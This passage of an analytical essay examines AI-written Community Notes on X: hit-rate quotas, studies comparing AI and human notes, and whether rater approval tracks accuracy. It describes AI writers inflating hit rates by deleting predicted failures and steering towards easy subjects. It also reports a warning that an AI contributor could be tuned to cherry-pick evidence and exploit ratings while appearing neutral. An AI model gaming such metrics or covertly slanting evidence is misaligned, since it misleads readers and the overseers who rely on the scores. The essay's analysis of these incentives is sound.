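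The effect might be even larger. The 14-day calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, and Miller and colleagues do not say whether this exclusion covers notes deleted early. If it does, the hit rate becomes 15 / 90, or 16.7%, and the account may submit about 300 notes a day, provided its recent output is high enough.

X lets both AI and human writers delete their notes. The Community Writer can delete a note after only three or four ratings if its model makes a confident prediction, before X would normally reach a verdict. In Purnell's data, unhelpful AI notes collected about 57 ratings each, so deleting ten of them after five ratings each would save raters about 520 ratings.

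But deletion also changes what the hit rate measures. A deleted note still counts toward the total, but it doesn't cancel out a success as an unhelpful note does. An account can therefore raise its hit rate by getting better at predicting which notes will fail and deleting them, without writing better notes. Deletion also lets it avoid the penalty for several unhelpful notes in quick succession, and makes it easier to stay under the 10% limit on unhelpful notes that X sets for access to the larger lists.

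Whether this is gaming depends on what X wants the hit rate to measure. Deletion reduces an account's burden on raters, which is a good reason to let it submit more, but it doesn't improve the account's notes. A payer who lets producers withdraw failing items should therefore count those items separately. Miller and colleagues do this when they compare writers, treating a note as low quality if X marked it unhelpful or its writer deleted it. In the example, the low-quality share is 10% with or without deletion.

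The deletion model also learned only to predict the verdict, so it cannot distinguish false notes from accurate ones that divide raters and would delete both.

### Why studies of AI notes disagree

Studies from outside X seem to contradict one another about whether AI notes do better than human ones. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Both researchers had worked with X staff on the 2025 proposal. Purnell's study for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, compared all 31,464 AI notes with all 392,451 human notes. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) looked mainly at collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and revises in response to people's suggestions.

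| Study | Period | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Purnell | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

Li and Bakker's AI writer did worse than people partly because it started later. X released a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, but people could write a note as soon as they saw the post. When both wrote about a post, 66% of the human notes came before the AI ones. The typical AI note got 22 ratings and the typical human note got 51. The bridging formula pulls every note's score towards zero, and the effect is stronger when a note has few ratings, so a late note can miss the threshold even if raters like it.

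To reduce this problem, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. The share that would have been shown was 2.40% for AI notes and 1.89% for human notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both shares were low because the recalculation left so few ratings.

AI notes had a small advantage over human notes. When one person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave the two the same rating 71.0% of the time, rated the AI note higher 15.8% of the time, and rated the human note higher 13.2% of the time. The advantage also varied with the raters' politics. On a scale where "not helpful" is 0 and "helpful" is 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters.

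Purnell's much larger gap is probably due in large part to the choice of posts. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already flagged, while people write about anything they like. On the posts that Li and Bakker's AI writer chose, 18.02% of human notes succeeded, about twice the 8.9% that Purnell found for human notes in general and almost exactly his figure for AI notes. AI writers may also have got the easier posts within each subject, so the choice of posts could still explain the gap even though AI notes did better in every subject Purnell examined, including politics, where X showed 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human ones.

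Another, less important difference is that human writers can submit notes arguing that a post is not misleading, while AI accounts cannot. These made up 17.6% of human notes. Even if X showed none of them, excluding them would raise the human rate only to about 10.9%.

Purnell prefers to count only notes that received a verdict. By that measure, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes succeeded. This avoids penalising writers for a shortage of raters, but deleting notes can change the success rate a lot. The hypothetical account had 25 notes with a verdict, of which 15 (60%) succeeded. Deleting the ten failures in time would have raised its success rate to 100%.

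He also estimates that if another 7,040 AI notes got enough ratings, X would show about 6,193 of them. That assumes notes with few ratings are as good as notes with many. But some may have few ratings because raters saw them and didn't think they were worth rating.

Collaborative notes did far worse than either AI or human notes, with only 1.8% shown. People's suggestions improved them, especially suggestions that challenged the earlier draft's main claim. But the typical collaborative note had only five raters, compared with 12 for an AI note and 23 for a human one. Each revision counts as a new note and needs new ratings, yet only 40.9% of people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. A better draft can therefore fail because too few people rate it. The comparison may also be unfair, because 76.5% of the posts with collaborative notes had no other notes, and those posts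 may have been harder to correct or less widely seen.

### Who writes the notes now

In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes that X showed, according to Indicator. The previous autumn, eight AI accounts had written between 5% and 10% of the notes shown each day.

Indicator described a small group of hobbyists and researchers with growing power over fact-checking on X. It has since become clearer that X itself holds much of this power. Raters still decide which notes appear, but X increasingly supplies the notes they choose from. The Community Writer alone produced more than half of the notes shown in June, and DiResta, a researcher who studies election rumours and runs an AI writer, says that X operates the six AI accounts that dominate the programme.

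Bridging limits how far any writer can openly favour one side, but it is a weaker defence against subtler choices. According to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*, the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions warned that someone could tune an AI contributor to select evidence and exploit the ratings while appearing neutral. A writer that produces half the notes could also have a large effect by leaving some subjects out.

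### Choosing subjects that raters agree on

The quota gives writers a reason to avoid divisive subjects. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes an AI writer built to correct rumours about American elections. DiResta reviews each note before submitting it. Raters often rejected or ignored the AI writer's well-supported corrections. One note about a false story that a politician had been in a mental institution got only five ratings. People and AI accounts had proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent posts spreading the story, and about 2% had succeeded when DiResta checked.

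The AI writer also began covering health to raise its output. Its notes on uncontroversial matters, such as the causes of body odour, did well, but raters reacted badly to notes saying that COVID vaccines are safe.

This makes sense under X's rules. Suppose an account's notes have a hit rate of 2% on elections and 20% on easy subjects such as body odour. If it writes only about elections, it may submit six notes a day. If 44% of its notes are on easy subjects, its overall hit rate is 10% and it may eventually submit 50 notes a day, including 28 about elections. Adding the easy notes lets it submit nearly five times as many election notes. But a developer who cares only about reach would drop elections and submit 500 easy notes a day.

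DiResta's case is clear evidence that the quota affects what a producer makes, even without payment. The body odour notes may well be useful, so writing them is not necessarily gaming. But a payer who wants corrections on contested subjects would need a separate quota for them, or a standard adjusted for the difficulty of each subject.

AI writers also waste raters' time on posts that need no correction. In Purnell's data, raters gave "note not needed" as a reason in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings on AI notes, compared with 42.4% of those on human notes. Some of the unneeded AI notes fact-checked jokes. The quota discourages such notes if enough people rate them, but a note that raters ignore does less harm to an account's hit rate.

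### Does approval track accuracy?

None of these four studies establishes that the AI notes X shows are accurate, because all of them measure success by raters' approval. The sources cited by Li and Bakker's AI writer averaged 3.48 for factual reporting on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.21 for those cited by people, which is some indirect evidence of accuracy. But those averages cover only the sources that a rating service had assessed, and a note can misrepresent a reliable source.

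Raters have also rejected some obvious errors. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found that raters declined to approve AI notes written as if Donald Trump were no longer president. They also did not approve an AI note that misdated a 2025 protest video to 2017, but screenshots of the draft spread and a senator repeated the claim. Ratings determine which notes X shows, but a false draft can still spread because raters see it first.

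These cases show that raters catch some false notes, but they don't show how many raters miss. Raters do not seem to think AI notes are much more accurate than human ones. In Purnell's data, about 10% of all ratings of AI notes and 11% of ratings of human notes were negative and gave "incorrect" as a reason. AI notes did better mainly on tone, with fewer complaints of bias or speculation. A neutral tone is useful, but a writer would also learn to produce it if raters rewarded it regardless of the facts.

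Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. X did not allow AI writers until 2025, so the study provides no evidence about the accuracy of notes from a generator trained to win approval.

The evidence that approval misses accurate notes is much stronger. In June 2026 a false claim spread that a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. DiResta (2026) reported in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that X showed none of the about fifty notes written to correct it. Before the November midterms, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found no note on 93.1% of the posts it had identified as making false claims about the elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study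 says*. A low hit rate can therefore result from a divisive subject as easily as from a bad writer.

X publishes its notes and ratings, so outsiders could test accuracy with the kind of audit described for the recipe site. Fact-checkers would judge a random sample of the AI notes shown in each period, without knowing who wrote them or when. They would need about 440 notes per period to detect a rise in the share of wrong notes from 5% to 10%, and the Community Writer had about 3,600 successes in June. At Purnell's middle estimate of an hour's work per note at $55.11 an hour, each sample would cost about $24,000.
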